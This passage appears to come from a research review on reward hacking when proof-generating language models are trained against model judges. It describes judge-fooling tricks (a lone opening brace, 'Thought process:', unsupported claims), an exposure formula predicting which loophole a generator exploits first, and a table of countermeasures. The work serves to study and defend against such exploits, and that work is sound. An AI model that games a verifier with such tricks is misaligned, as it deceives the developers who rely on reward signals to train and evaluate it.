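Better judges were exploited less. At first, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller generator's wrong answers and 22% of the larger one's. Late in training it accepted 47% and 54%, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. A judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted how far exploitation went (a rank correlation of −0.69). The judge's lead over the generator predicted this less well. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the small generator than the 7-billion-parameter judge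 had over the larger one, yet the small generator reached Wang's main threshold for exploitation 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairs are too few to separate the two explanations formally, but the comparison suggests that having a weaker generator is not enough reason to rely on a mediocre verifier.

The study also shows that accuracy during training can be misleading. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of the larger generator's randomly sampled answers had risen by 23 points. When it gave its single most probable answer, the gain was only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Training had mainly made the generator give its most probable answers more consistently.

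### Predicting which loophole a generator will find

Some exploits have nothing to do with mathematics. Model judges that compare an answer with a reference sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of these tricks a generator would exploit first. They argue that the generator has to produce a trick before the judge can reward it, so both rates matter. With 256 responses per training step, they define:

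exposure = 256 × share of responses that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a generator uses one trick in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. Its exposure is about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. If the judge accepts another trick 90% of the time but the generator uses it in only 0.5% of responses, its exposure is about 1.2. The generator should therefore exploit the less reliable trick first.

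Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges in 36 main runs. They counted exploitation only if the share of wrong, accepted responses using a trick rose at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests. This criterion excludes the judge's initial errors. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The first trick to meet the criterion had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

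The researchers had planted these tricks. The original model produced any of the 14 kinds in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers started 33 of the main runs from models fine-tuned on data that included the tricks. In the three runs without planted tricks, the model exploited none within 300 steps. The study therefore shows which known trick a generator comes to favor, but not how often a generator discovers one.

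All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where a trick that the judge accepts is often the only success in its group of attempts. Under GRPO, if the judge accepts one of eight attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. If it accepts six of eight, each accepted attempt gets only +0.58. Proof training concentrates on problems that the generator usually fails, so a single false acceptance can have more influence than a correct proof of an easier theorem.

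Lyu and colleagues also found that accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from being exploited. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, the generator exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. This is compatible with Wang's finding that better judges resisted longer, because his generators used ordinary wrong solutions, the kind he had tested the judges on, but a brace on its own hardly ever appears in a normal accuracy test.

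### Which countermeasure stops which exploit

The table compares six countermeasures against four kinds of exploit. Some entries are inferred from how the methods work, because no study has tested all six on proofs.

| Countermeasure | Malformed text | Claims without content | Flaws the verifier sometimes catches | Flaws it never catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Stops known kinds | No | No | No |
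| Regrading with stricter instructions | If the instructions cover it | If the instructions cover it | Partly | No |
| Stronger judge | Mostly | Mostly | Fewer get through | Some become detectable |
| Retraining on new proofs | If the labels are right | If the labels are right | Yes | No |
| Meta-verification | No | No | Indirectly | No |
| Audits with true labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the auditor finds them |

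**Input filters** are easy to apply and reliably block tricks that someone has already described, but the generator can switch to another trick. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick by rule, and each time the generator exploited a different one. Calculating exposure in advance correctly predicted which trick the generator would switch to in three of the four runs. Developers could use the same calculation to decide which tricks to block first, provided they know which ones to look for.

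**Regrading** showed that about half of the exploiting science model's score depended on unsupported claims. But Wang and colleagues regraded only the answers that their keyword search had flagged, and they had to recognise the trick before they could write an instruction against it. For their final comparison, they used a more general safeguard. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to quote the passage that satisfied each content criterion, and they checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. A proof verifier could similarly quote the lines that prove each case. This would expose a missing case, but not a false step within a case.

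**Stronger judges** have the best experimental support of the countermeasures, from Mahmoud and colleagues and from Wang. They cost more to run, and a developer training the most capable model may not have a stronger one to use. A panel of strong models can also miss the same errors, as the overrated proofs at IMO 2026 suggest.

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it receives. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with their strong judge, judges given the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually accurate, concise and relevant. Marking schemes for proofs can have similar flaws. The scheme in the QED-Nano review gave a point on IMO 2025 Problem 6 for restating the problem in terms of permutations, a step the evaluator considered too trivial for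 any credit.

Developers without a stronger judge may still be able to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers with the criteria hidden. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's assessment (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's. With the weak judge, the reward kept rising to the end, so it didn't show when to stop. Moya and colleagues' proof means such a measure can't work in every case, but it could be a useful warning where detailed marking schemes exist.

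**Retraining the verifier on new proofs** is DeepSeek's main defence and the only one of the six designed to adapt as the generator changes. The evidence for it is mostly indirect, because all three controlled studies kept their judges fixed. They show the problem retraining is meant to solve, but not how well it works. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. If the same relation holds for mathematical errors, and retraining cuts how often the verifier accepts a certain flaw from 60% to 6%, the generator would take about ten times as many steps to exploit it, perhaps long enough for the next round of retraining. This depends on the labelling process catching the flaw.

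**Meta-verification** mainly prevents a different kind of exploitation, in which the verifier earns reward by inventing faults. When a generator exploits a verifier, the verifier reports no serious fault, so the meta-verifier has little or nothing to reject. Meta-verification can still help indirectly by filtering out invented faults. DeepSeek's labelling process can then use an objection that only a few verifier runs raise, which gives the next verifier better training data. None of the studies measures whether this reduces exploitation.

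**Audits** can identify errors that the verifier accepts. In Moya and colleagues' method, an auditor checks some of the accepted responses and labels each one correct or incorrect. A correction to the training update then uses these labels to make correct responses more likely and accepted errors less likely. They prove that this works if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards errors. In their experiments, including one with a language model, auditing some of the responses reduced accepted errors and increased correctness. They haven't tested the method on long proofs, where true labels are much harder to obtain.

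Audits can also be used just to detect exploitation, and the amount of marking then depends on how small an increase in flawed proofs they have to detect. If mathematicians marked 100 randomly chosen accepted proofs early in training and another 100 later, a rise in the share of flawed proofs from 10% to 30% would be clear. To distinguish a rise from 10% to 15% from chance at the usual 95% level, they would need to mark about 330 proofs each time. At the pace of the *Open Proof Corpus* judges, that would take one person about seven weeks.
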